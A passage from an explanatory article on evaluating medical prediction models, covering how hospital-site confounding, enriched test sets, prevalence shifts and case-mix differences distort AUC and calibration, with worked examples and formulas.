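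A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The hospitals also differed in patients and labels. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to move, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

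### Later evidence on site recognition

The same inflation occurs in breast screening. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a cancer model on mammograms from a hospital in St Louis and from a British collection whose compilers had added cancer cases. They call this inflation the "AUC paradox". The row for site alone is again a calculation.

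| | US | UK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers / screening exams | 102 / 11,593 (0.9%) | 590 / 1,880 (31.4%) | 692 / 13,473 (5.1%) |
| AUC from site alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| AUC, original model | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| AUC, model retrained on balanced data | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

Tsue and colleagues retrained the model on cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from the two sources. The retrained model performed better than the original in each country but worse in the pooled data, so a developer who chose between them by pooled AUC would have picked the worse model.

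Pooling different kinds of patient within one hospital has a similar effect. In St Louis, cancer was present in 0.9% of screening exams and 10.2% of diagnostic exams, which doctors order to investigate a possible problem. The AUC was about 0.86 in each group but 0.903 when the two were pooled. Adding hospital patients to a screening cohort to get more cases can inflate the AUC in the same way.

More varied training data does not reliably stop a model from using the site to predict disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on one hospital's data, then added data from a second. They measured accuracy separately for cases and non-cases at each hospital and kept the lowest of the four figures. The extra data reduced this lowest figure in 43% of 108 comparisons, even though the test set included patients from the second hospital. In most of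 those comparisons, accuracy rose for patients whose disease status could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. Equalising prevalence between the hospitals often helped, but not always.

Foundation models, which developers pretrain on huge collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks, also retain information about the site an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten that read tissue slides. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the medical centre from the output of all but one of them with 93% to 99% accuracy. For chest X-ray models, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports 85.7% accuracy in identifying the scanner's maker from 15 possibilities, but 46.6% in identifying the institution from 37. In *Batch Effects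 In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), the output of two brain-scan models predicted the site better than the diagnosis.

These results show that the information is available, but not that a model relies on it to diagnose disease. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that a classifier could identify the site using brain-scan models that had not yet been trained on any scans. Site differences are in the images themselves, and some reflect the people each centre recruited as well as its scanner.

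### Clear cases against healthy people

Enrichment means raising the share of cases in a test set above its natural level. If researchers sample cases and non-cases separately and at random from the population where the model would be used, enrichment changes only the prevalence and does not inflate sensitivity, specificity or the AUC.

Many enriched sets are not random in this way. In a typical case-control study, researchers take patients with an established diagnosis from a specialist clinic and compare them with healthy volunteers. Mild cases are scarce, and people with conditions that resemble the disease are absent. In the previous section's first example, the model had a sensitivity of 0.88, a specificity of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.95 on the hospital's full mix of patients. On only severe cases and healthy people, these figures would rise to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99.

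Adding obvious non-cases to a test set is enough to produce part of this effect. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out that someone could do this deliberately to raise a model's apparent performance.

Two analyses of published test evaluations estimate the size of the inflation using the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in cases divided by the odds in non-cases. The relative version divides the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a design flaw by that in studies without it.

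In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues examined 218 evaluations and found that studies comparing a diseased group with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, a threefold increase would make both appear to be 0.87. In 2006 Rutjes and colleagues analysed 487 studies and estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9 for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls, which would make both appear to be 0.90. However, only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.

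The inflation also varied greatly between tests. It was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol problems. A larger analysis of 705 studies found no statistically significant average effect of case-control design. Readers can therefore expect a comparison of severe cases with healthy people to overstate a model's accuracy, but they can't correct the published figure by dividing it by three.

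Similar evidence for prediction models is harder to interpret. *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer* suggests that enriched case-control cohorts may overestimate how well these models rank patients. In the same review, though, the C-index, which is closely related to the AUC, was often above 0.85 in validation cohorts with fewer than 50 cancers and tended towards 0.75 to 0.80 in those with more than 300. Chance and selective publication in small studies could produce much of that pattern.

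### Retinal scans without the other diseases

Both the cases and the non-cases in a test set affect a model's measured accuracy, as results for a model of age-related macular degeneration (AMD) show. *Automated deep learning-based AMD detection and staging in real-world OCT datasets* (Leingang, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which was trained mostly on three-dimensional retinal scans from two English hospitals. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on a public research dataset from Duke University, with 269 AMD patients and 115 people with healthy eyes, but 0.90 on the paper's own test set of 96 hospital scans.

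Leingang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of real-world data. That is probably part of the reason, since their hospital scans often show several signs of disease at once and include very early cases. But the model also had an easier task at Duke, where it only had to separate AMD from healthy eyes. In the hospital scans it had to identify particular signs and stages of AMD, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of patient selection alone.

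The hospital test set was itself easier to classify than the scans a clinic would see. The team had limited it to patients with an AMD diagnosis, plus a few healthy eyes, and had removed poor-quality scans and scans showing other eye diseases. When they ran the model on 121,608 scans from UK Biobank, which still included those diseases, its PPV for active abnormal blood vessels caused by AMD was only 0.14.

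Low prevalence alone would reduce the PPV, but most of the false alarms came from other diseases. The model detects these vessels by the fluid they leak into the retina, and diabetes and blocked veins can also cause such fluid. When a specialist counted fluid from any disease as correct, the PPV rose to 0.89, so about 75 of every 100 flagged scans showed real fluid with a different cause. A test set of any size could not have revealed this if it contained only AMD patients and healthy eyes.

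The UK Biobank test provides little evidence about missed cases because the specialist graded only the scans that the model had flagged, except in a small group of people over 75 that included just two cases of retinal fluid.

### Using enrichment properly

Enriching a test set can be justified when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, researchers would have to examine 10,000 people to find about 100 cases, and with many fewer cases they could not estimate sensitivity precisely. An enriched set can supply the cases, provided they include mild and early disease in realistic proportions. The researchers should then calculate PPV for the prevalence at which doctors will use the model, instead of using the PPV measured in the enriched set.

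The RARE25 challenge, a 2025 competition, did this. Its task, described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), was to find early cancerous changes in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has altered the lining of the gullet. Patients have regular examinations because a few develop cancer. Teams trained their models on 3,095 public images, 158 of which showed such changes. The organisers kept a hidden test set of 26,408 images from 12 centres.

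Of the hidden images, 3,232 (12%) were positive, a far higher share than doctors would see in routine surveillance. The organisers therefore kept all 23,176 negative images and randomly sampled one positive image for every 100 negatives. They repeated this 1,000 times and reported the median of each measure. The main measure was PPV at the threshold where a model detects 90% of positive images, and the others were the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

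| Best result among 11 teams | Full test set (12% positive) | Resampled to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV at 90% sensitivity | 0.320 | 0.035 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.822 | 0.532 |

The winning model had an AUC of 0.920 on the full set, but at a realistic prevalence it would raise about 28 false alarms for every correct alarm. Its PPV of 0.320 on the full set implies that it flags about 27% of negative images. By Bayes' theorem, that rate gives a PPV of 0.033 when there is one positive per 100 negatives.

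Resampling corrects the number of positive images but not how advanced the lesions in them are. Jaspers and colleagues found that every team detected the advanced lesions in their illustrative examples, while most missed the subtlest ones. If the test set has more advanced lesions than routine surveillance does, even 0.035 is too optimistic. The measure also relies on thresholds chosen for each model using the test images, which a clinic could not do in advance.

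One team's model had a mean AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the public images, which came from two centres, but 0.771 on a separate development set. A difference in prevalence alone would not explain this drop, so either the images or patients also differed in other ways, or the cross-validation was too optimistic.

### Checks on a published test set

The simplest protection against pooling is to ask for the AUC within each site. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance at four hospitals, reports one for each combination of antibiotic and hospital. For urine samples from inpatients, the median AUC was 0.765 and the range was 0.610 to 0.873. A single pooled figure would not have shown this spread. Prevalence can also differ by department, scanner and reason for the examination, so the AUC is worth calculating within each of these groups too.

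If a paper gives only a pooled AUC, a reader can often work out what the site alone would score. With two sites, the formula is

site-only AUC = (share of cases from the high-prevalence site + share of non-cases from the low-prevalence site) / 2

With more sites, the reader can score each patient by their site's prevalence and calculate the AUC. Suppose someone pooled the two Korean ECG cohorts from the first section. The emergency department supplied 531 of the 563 cases, or 94%, and the check-up centre supplied 60,679 of the 64,677 non-cases, also 94%. Scoring people only by where they had the ECG would give an AUC of 0.94, slightly higher than the ECG program achieved among the emergency patients.

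The calculation can also show that pooling had little effect. Zech and colleagues' network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). But nearly all the portable X-rays came from the wards, so predicting pneumonia from the department alone would give an AUC of only 0.51. Pooling the departments could therefore hardly have inflated the result.

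Neither check detects a case-control design at a single site. To detect one, a reader has to find out where the researchers found the non-cases, why those people had the test, what other illnesses they have, and whom the exclusions removed. Specificity for each kind of non-case is more useful than one overall figure. Before anyone ran the AMD study's model on a general population, for example, it would have been useful to know how often the model flagged eyes with diabetic swelling.

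## Deciding in advance which measures should change

Prevalence, severity, look-alike conditions and pooling can each raise or lower a model's measured performance, so a researcher who has already seen the results can nearly always find one that seems to explain them. Writing down the expected changes beforehand makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives a rule for predicting these changes. It argues that a change in case mix should typically affect either discrimination or calibration but not both, depending on whether the predictors are causes or effects of the outcome.

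### Causes and effects as predictors

Age and high cholesterol help cause heart attacks, so a model that uses them to predict a future heart attack works in the causal direction. Most prognostic models are roughly of this kind. A heart attack in progress causes chest pain and ECG changes, so a model that uses these to detect it works backwards from effects to cause. This anti-causal direction is typical of diagnosis.

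Van Amsterdam defines a case-mix shift as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that leads from causes to effects stays the same.

| | What differs between settings | What stays the same | What should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors cause the outcome | The mix of predictor values | The risk for a given set of predictor values | Calibration |
| Outcome causes the predictors | Prevalence | The data of cases, and the data of non-cases | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
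| A third factor causes both | How common that factor is | Neither of the above | Neither |

Yellow fingers as a predictor of lung cancer belong in the last row, because smoking causes both.

In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts cardiovascular events from age and diabetes moves from general practice to a diabetes clinic. Everyone at the clinic has diabetes, so diabetes no longer helps to rank patients and the AUC should fall. But a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in either place, so the predicted risks should still be right. In another example, a model that detects strokes on CT scans moves from an ordinary hospital to a stroke centre. Strokes look the same on the scans, so the AUC should stay the same, but strokes are more common at the stroke centre, so the predicted probabilities will be too low.

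### The two theorems

Let X be a patient's data, Y the outcome (1 or 0), f(X) the model's predicted probability and E the setting. The first theorem covers prediction from causes and assumes that

P_E(X, Y) = P_E(X) × P(Y | X)

Only the first term on the right depends on the setting. For a patient with data x, the model's error is

ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|

The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average of ξ(x) over everyone in a setting, where 0 is perfect. If ξ(x) is 0 for every kind of patient in the development setting, and the new setting contains no other kinds of patient, the ICI is 0 in both, because the new setting only changes the weights in an average of zeros.

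Both conditions are strict. A model developed on people aged 40 to 69 is not guaranteed to predict accurately for 80-year-olds. A good calibration plot also doesn't show that predictions are correct for every kind of patient. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a group of general practice patients. Half have diabetes and a true risk of 30%, and the other half have a true risk of 10%. The plot looks perfect because 20% of the group have the event, but at the diabetes clinic, 30% of the people with the same prediction would have it.

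The second theorem covers prediction from effects and assumes that

P_E(X, Y) = P_E(Y) × P(X | Y)

In the prevalence shift from the earlier calculations, P(Y) differs between settings but P(X | Y) does not. Sensitivity at a threshold τ is P(f(X) > τ | Y = 1) and specificity is P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y = 0). Both depend only on P(X | Y), so they stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUC. The only other requirement is that each setting has both cases and non-cases, so the result holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or predicts poorly.

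The first theorem does not prove that the AUC will change. Van Amsterdam describes a population with two groups, one with risks around 25% and the other around 75%. Lowering the first group's risks towards 0% raises the AUC, and lowering the second group's towards 50% reduces it, so the two changes can cancel out.

### The simulation

Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorems with one prognostic and one diagnostic model in three imaginary settings. In the prognostic model, each person's risk is drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and the predictor x is the log-odds of that risk. In the diagnostic model, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for cases and 0 for non-cases. The distributions and prevalences below come from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from them.

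| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prognosis:** distribution of risk | Beta(2, 20) | Beta(5, 10) | Beta(10, 20) |
| Mean risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| ICI of a correct model from screening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Diagnosis:** prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ICI of a correct model from screening | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

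The paper describes the three settings as having low, intermediate and high outcome prevalence, but in the prognostic version general practice and the hospital have the same mean risk of one third. The difference in AUC between these two comes entirely from the spread of risks. About two-thirds of the general practice patients have risks between 22% and 45%, while about two-thirds of the hospital patients have risks between 25% and 42%, and this narrower spread makes the hospital patients harder to rank. Fewer hospital patients than general practice patients have risks near 50%, so the hospital's lower AUC can't be explained by van Amsterdam's suggestion that a lower AUC may mean more such patients.

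In the diagnostic version, a patient with x = 0.5 is halfway between the averages for cases and non-cases. That value is equally likely in both groups, so the patient's probability of disease equals the local prevalence. The model from the screening setting gives this patient a 20% probability everywhere, but the true probability is 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital.

### The test on published models

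To test the rule on real models, van Amsterdam reused a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. It had the necessary data for 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, the paper calculated the relative change in AUC:

δ = (AUC in validation − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is therefore a change of −20%. If diagnostic models predict from effects, δ should vary only by chance for diagnostic models and more than that for prognostic models. The variance of δ was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 15.10), so its standard deviation was nearly three times as large.

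This is the predicted direction, but the evidence is limited. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. The prognostic models may also have been tested in settings less like those where they were developed, or may have overfitted their development data. Either would widen the spread of δ regardless of the causal direction. The review had no quantitative data on calibration, so it could not test the half of the rule that concerns calibration. Van Amsterdam acknowledges these gaps in the data and that "diagnostic" and "prognostic" may be too crude as proxies for the causal direction.

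### Mixed predictors, severity and referral

Few real models use only causes or only effects of the outcome as predictors. Many diagnostic models include both age, which can contribute to the disease, and symptoms that result from it. Van Amsterdam accepts this and cites evidence that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence as a sign that real diagnostic models depart from the rule.

When a disease is defined by a cut-off on a measurement, that measurement can affect both the predictor and the outcome. In the Korean ECG studies, a low ejection fraction changes the ECG and also determines who counts as a case. If hospital patients have lower ejection fractions than people at check-ups, the diagram in the last row of the first table applies, and discrimination and calibration may both differ between the two groups.

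The way people enter a cohort can also reverse the rule, so predicting which measures will change requires knowing how people were selected as well as the causal direction. The proofs depend on which distribution stays fixed, and the causal direction is only a reason to expect one or the other. A cough is an effect of lung disease, so a model based on coughing is anti-causal. But people see a doctor because they cough, and, as in the earlier example, this selection changes the sensitivity of a cough but not its PPV, which is the pattern the rule assigns to prognosis. Conversely, researchers who sample survivors and non-survivors separately to test a prognostic model would preserve its AUC but distort its calibration.

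### Cognitive impairment in simulated populations

The most detailed experiment on causes and effects as predictors predates the rule. Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, started from 1,737 participants in a North American study of Alzheimer's disease, 70% of whom had cognitive impairment. They drew a diagram of the causal links between 17 variables, estimated the strength of each link and used the estimates to generate artificial populations. They then changed one thing at a time, such as average age or the frequency of the APOE ε4 gene variant, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times.

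One set of models used only direct causes of impairment, including age, education, APOE ε4 and two proteins in spinal fluid. Another used only its effects, such as brain volumes and scores on a short memory and thinking test. When the average age fell from about 74 to 35, the ICI of a logistic regression worsened by 0.009 when the predictors were causes and by 0.300 when they were effects. When APOE ε4 became rarer, the two differed by only 0.008.

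The changes in AUC were small and followed no consistent pattern. With causes as predictors, the AUC hardly changed in any setting. With effects as predictors, it fell by 0.02 in the youngest population but rose by 0.03 in two others.

These results support the claim that predicting from causes preserves calibration, but they don't cleanly test the claim about predicting from effects. Impairment was only slightly rarer in the youngest population (68.3%, down from 70.0%), so a prevalence shift can't explain a loss of 0.300. Average test scores still rose from 27.3 to 29.6 out of 30, so age must have affected them other than through impairment, and the model would have underestimated younger people's risk of impairment. Van Amsterdam accordingly classes this experiment as a mixture of the anti-causal and third-factor diagrams. The population is also odd, because two-thirds of its 35-year-olds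 have cognitive impairment. The original study enrolled nobody under 55, and Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimated age effects contradict medical knowledge.

The experiment also shows why the first theorem requires a correct model. Two more flexible methods, random forests and boosted trees, were already less well calibrated than logistic regression in the original population. Their calibration changed between settings even when all the predictors were causes of the outcome.

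### Causes that the model leaves out

In another setting, Fehr and colleagues changed the process that determines tau, one of the spinal fluid proteins, and the prevalence of impairment rose from 70.0% to 82.3%. Logistic regression with all the direct causes, including tau, stayed calibrated. Models that used only age, sex and APOE ε4 lost calibration because people with the same values of these predictors now had a higher risk.

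Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, develop this into a general objection. They consider a yes-or-no marker T, such as a BRCA1 mutation, and an outcome D, such as breast cancer. Some people with the mutation never get cancer, so cancer must also require something else, U. Some people without it do get cancer, so there must be an alternative cause, V:

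D = (T or V) and U

If the three occur independently within a population, the marker's PPV equals the frequency of U, and the risk in people without the marker equals the frequency of U times the frequency of V. The table gives their numerical example.

| | Original population | Only the marker is more common | All three are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of T / U / V | 25% / 75% / 50% | 33% / 75% / 50% | 33% / 80% / 67% |
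| Frequency of the outcome | 47% | 50% | 62% |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NPV | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The middle column shows van Amsterdam's causal case, in which risks stay the same but sensitivity and specificity change. Sadatsafavi and colleagues don't dispute the arithmetic, but they doubt that populations differ only in the one cause that researchers happened to measure. QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk, has up to 22 predictors, but its predictions transfer unchanged only if everything it omits, such as environmental exposures and the quality of preventive care, is distributed the same way elsewhere. Sadatsafavi and colleagues sketch a parallel argument for diagnosis, where sensitivity and specificity stay fixed only if whatever else affects the test result is distributed the same way in both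 places.

Surgical data suggest that this objection matters in practice. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, used data from six academic hospitals to predict whether bowel cancer would return after surgery to remove tumours that had spread to the liver. The models trained on patients from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had an average ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz, Austria. Five-year survival without recurrence was 22% at Johns Hopkins and 62% in Graz. The Graz patients had fewer tumours, but the tumours were larger and had more often reached the lymph nodes, so the recorded predictors don't obviously explain the gap. Bertsimas and colleagues point to standards of care and unmeasured factors such as tumour genetics. The models may also have been inaccurate even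 for Johns Hopkins patients, because they were trained on only 157 of them.

The same predictor can also mean different things in two places. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family history of prostate cancer. Research studies record any affected relative, whereas clinics tend to record only striking cases, so a "yes" in a clinic's records implies a higher risk. The paper also describes CHARGE-AF, a model from community cohorts that underestimated the risk of atrial fibrillation among stroke patients at an academic hospital. It attributes this to the patients' higher underlying risk, but that explanation is incomplete, because the predictions would have risen too if the model's predictors had captured the higher risk. Something outside the model must differ, perhaps the stroke itself or closer heart monitoring afterwards.

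Other recent results are mixed. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), men's C-statistic, a measure closely related to the AUC, fell from 0.845 to 0.821 between the first and fourth years of follow-up, while the ICI rose only from 0.001 to 0.003. This fits the rule for prognosis, and probably happened because high-risk people had their events and left the group. But in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which covers Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, a prognostic model ranked later patients as accurately as earlier ones but predicted too many deaths. Both studies compare periods rather than care settings.

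Van Amsterdam suggests that developers could restrict a model to causes of the outcome if they need dependable calibration, or to its effects if they need dependable discrimination. However, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks, some of them in health, and found that using all available predictors always gave better accuracy than using only causes, in both new and familiar populations. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposed causes had an unstable relation to the outcome, so the conditions for the theory did not hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help developers much, because they would also struggle to find predictors that meet those conditions. Nastl and Hardt's results also concern accuracy, whereas using only causes is supposed to protect calibration.

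### When both measures hold steady

Van Amsterdam regards a steady AUC with steady calibration as weaker evidence of robustness than one steady measure and one that changes, though most readers would consider two steady measures the best possible result of an external validation. If a diagnostic model predicts a disease from its effects and prevalence differs, its calibration has to change. If calibration did not change, prevalence was probably about the same, and the validation is little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins models would have looked widely usable if they had been tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence rates were close to those in Baltimore.

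At least for prognosis, the settings can differ meaningfully even when both measures stay steady, although the paper claims otherwise. Suppose hospital patients are older and sicker than general practice patients, so that everyone's odds of the outcome are five times as high, but the spread of the log-odds stays at 0.57. Mean risk rises from about 9% to about 33%, yet a correct model stays calibrated and its AUC barely changes, from 0.66 to 0.65. Real changes in the measures can also go unnoticed in a small cohort. It is safer to check whether the cohorts differ by comparing their predictors and outcome frequencies directly.

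### Writing the expectation down

Researchers should record their expectations in the study protocol, with a date, before anyone compares predictions with outcomes. They should state whether the main predictors are causes or effects of the outcome, how people entered each cohort, and which measures should hold or change. Expectations are much more useful with numbers, because "the AUC may fall" fits almost any result. The first example below uses the hospital model from the prevalence calculations and assumes that it reads ECGs. The second uses the move from general practice to a diabetes clinic. The margins are illustrative.

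| | ECG model, hospital to population | Cardiovascular risk model, general practice to diabetes clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Main predictors | Effects of the disease | Causes of the outcome |
| Known difference | Prevalence falls from 30% to 1% | Everyone has diabetes |
| Should hold | AUC of 0.95, give or take 0.03 | Observed-to-expected ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Should change | Observed-to-expected ratio falls to about 0.08, PPV from 78% to 8% | AUC falls |
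| Likely departures | Milder cases lower sensitivity, healthier non-cases raise specificity | Clinic patients have more advanced diabetes, so predicted risks are too low |
| Would need another explanation | Specificity below 0.90 | Wrong risks even among patients with equally advanced diabetes |

The margins have to suit the size of the cohort. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.95 extends about 0.02 to 0.03 on either side, so a study with far fewer cases could not confirm that the AUC had changed by no more than 0.03.

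It is hard to say whether a neural network that reads ECGs predicts from the causes of a disease or from its effects, because an ECG shows signs of age and past illness as well as of the disease itself. Researchers who can't settle the causal direction should write down what each version of the causal diagram implies for their cohorts, and which result would distinguish the versions.

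## Separating case mix from faults in the model

A model's AUC can be lower in a new cohort because of differences in case mix, faults in the model, or both. Several methods estimate how much each contributes. The simplest needs only the model, the new cohort's predictor values and two numbers from the original study, while the most demanding needs enough cases in the new cohort to fit a model there.

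### How a correct model loses AUC

Suppose that every coefficient in a model is right, that the outcome is rare, and that the linear predictor L follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Non-cases make up nearly the whole cohort, so their scores follow almost the same curve. A person's chance of being a case is roughly proportional to exp(L), so the curve for cases is the original curve multiplied by exp(L):

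exp(L) × exp[−(L − μ)² / 2s²] ∝ exp[−(L − μ − s²)² / 2s²]

This is another bell curve of the same width, with a mean that is higher by s². The difference between a random case's score and a random non-case's score then has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC ≈ Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When the model is correct and the outcome is rare, the AUC depends only on the spread of the linear predictor.

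An age limit can considerably narrow the spread of a model's linear predictor. Suppose each year of age adds 0.083 to the linear predictor, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.3 per decade. Suppose also that the other predictors are unrelated to age and that their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard deviation of the linear predictor is then s = √((0.083 × SD of age)² + 0.7²).

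| Cohort | Standard deviation of age | Age part | s | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients of all adult ages | 16 years | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| People aged 40 to 69, evenly spread | 8.7 years | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| People all of the same age | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

A cohort with UK Biobank's age limits would reduce this model's AUC by 0.10, although the model gives every person the right risk.

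Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a version of the formula that also works for common outcomes, provided s is the standard deviation within cases and within non-cases. They tested it on 9,298 patients admitted to hospitals in Ontario with heart attacks. For a model with 33 predictors of death within 30 days, the formula gave an AUC of 0.855, against an actual 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 against an actual 0.759, probably because the distribution of age was further from a bell curve.

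Comparing predictors one at a time can miss a change in the spread of risk. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) simulated populations in which two predictors had the same means, standard deviations and effects, so a table of baseline characteristics would have looked the same for every population. When the correlation between the predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4, the AUC rose from 0.639 to 0.676. At the higher correlation, people with a high value of one predictor tended to have a high value of the other, so more people were at very high or very low risk.

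### Comparing the two cohorts

The linear predictor combines each person's predictor values into one number. A researcher can apply the model to everyone in the new cohort and compare the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor with those in the development data. This comparison needs no outcome data from the new cohort. A larger standard deviation in the new cohort suggests that the AUC should be higher there, and a higher mean suggests that the outcome should be more common.

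If the developers did not publish the standard deviation, their AUC gives a rough estimate of it. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* rearranges the formula to s = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), so a published AUC of 0.80 implies an s of about 1.2.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) add a second comparison in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. It needs individual records from both cohorts. They combine the cohorts and fit a "membership model", which uses the original model's predictors and the outcome to predict which cohort each person came from. If the membership model has an AUC near 0.5, the cohorts are practically the same, so a validation tests little more than reproducibility.

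Debray and colleagues' example is a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. The model uses seven patient characteristics and D-dimer, a blood test for clotting. They developed it in primary care and tested it on three other groups.

| | Development | Primary care 1 | Primary care 2 | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Had a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
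| Abnormal D-dimer | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| AUC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every linear predictor to make the average prediction right. The calibration slope is the factor by which to multiply the linear predictor so that its spread matches the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

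The first primary care group closely resembled the development group, and the linear predictor had almost the same standard deviation in both (1.45 and 1.47). Case mix therefore does not explain the small fall in AUC, which could easily be due to chance. The linear predictor varied more in the other two groups, and the AUC rose in both, as Debray and colleagues expected.

The wider spread may not explain the whole rise in AUC in the hospital, though. The slope of 1.12 suggests that the predictors were also more strongly related to clots there. When Debray and colleagues refitted the model on the hospital patients, the coefficient for an abnormal D-dimer was 2.96, compared with 2.43 in the development data. The intercept of 0.64 means that the odds of a clot were 1.9 times as high as predicted, which Debray and colleagues attributed to important predictors missing from the model. Comparing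 spreads shows whether case mix raised or lowered the AUC, but not how much of a rise came from case mix and how much from stronger predictors.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With a standard deviation of 1.45, the rare-outcome formula gives an AUC of 0.85 in the development group, but the actual AUC was 0.79. The formula assumes a rare outcome and a normally distributed linear predictor. Clots were not rare in this group, and a single yes-or-no blood test dominates the score, so the linear predictor is far from normal.

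Membership models can pick up differences that don't matter. Zech and colleagues found that a network that reads X-rays can identify the hospital almost perfectly, so a membership model built on the images would make any two hospitals look entirely different. A model built on age, diagnoses and other clinical facts is more informative. In small cohorts, a membership model can also overfit and exaggerate the differences.

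### The AUC to expect if the model is right

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that quantify the effect of case mix. The benchmark AUC is the AUC the model would have in the new cohort if all its predicted risks were correct. To calculate it, a researcher takes each person's predicted risk, draws a random outcome with that probability, and computes the model's AUC on these simulated outcomes. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, advise at least 100 draws per person. The method requires the new cohort's predictor values but not its outcomes.

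In *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (2016), van Klaveren and three co-authors replace the random draws with a formula, the model-based concordance. For a logistic model with predicted risks p, it is

benchmark AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs with pᵢ > pⱼ, divided by Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs

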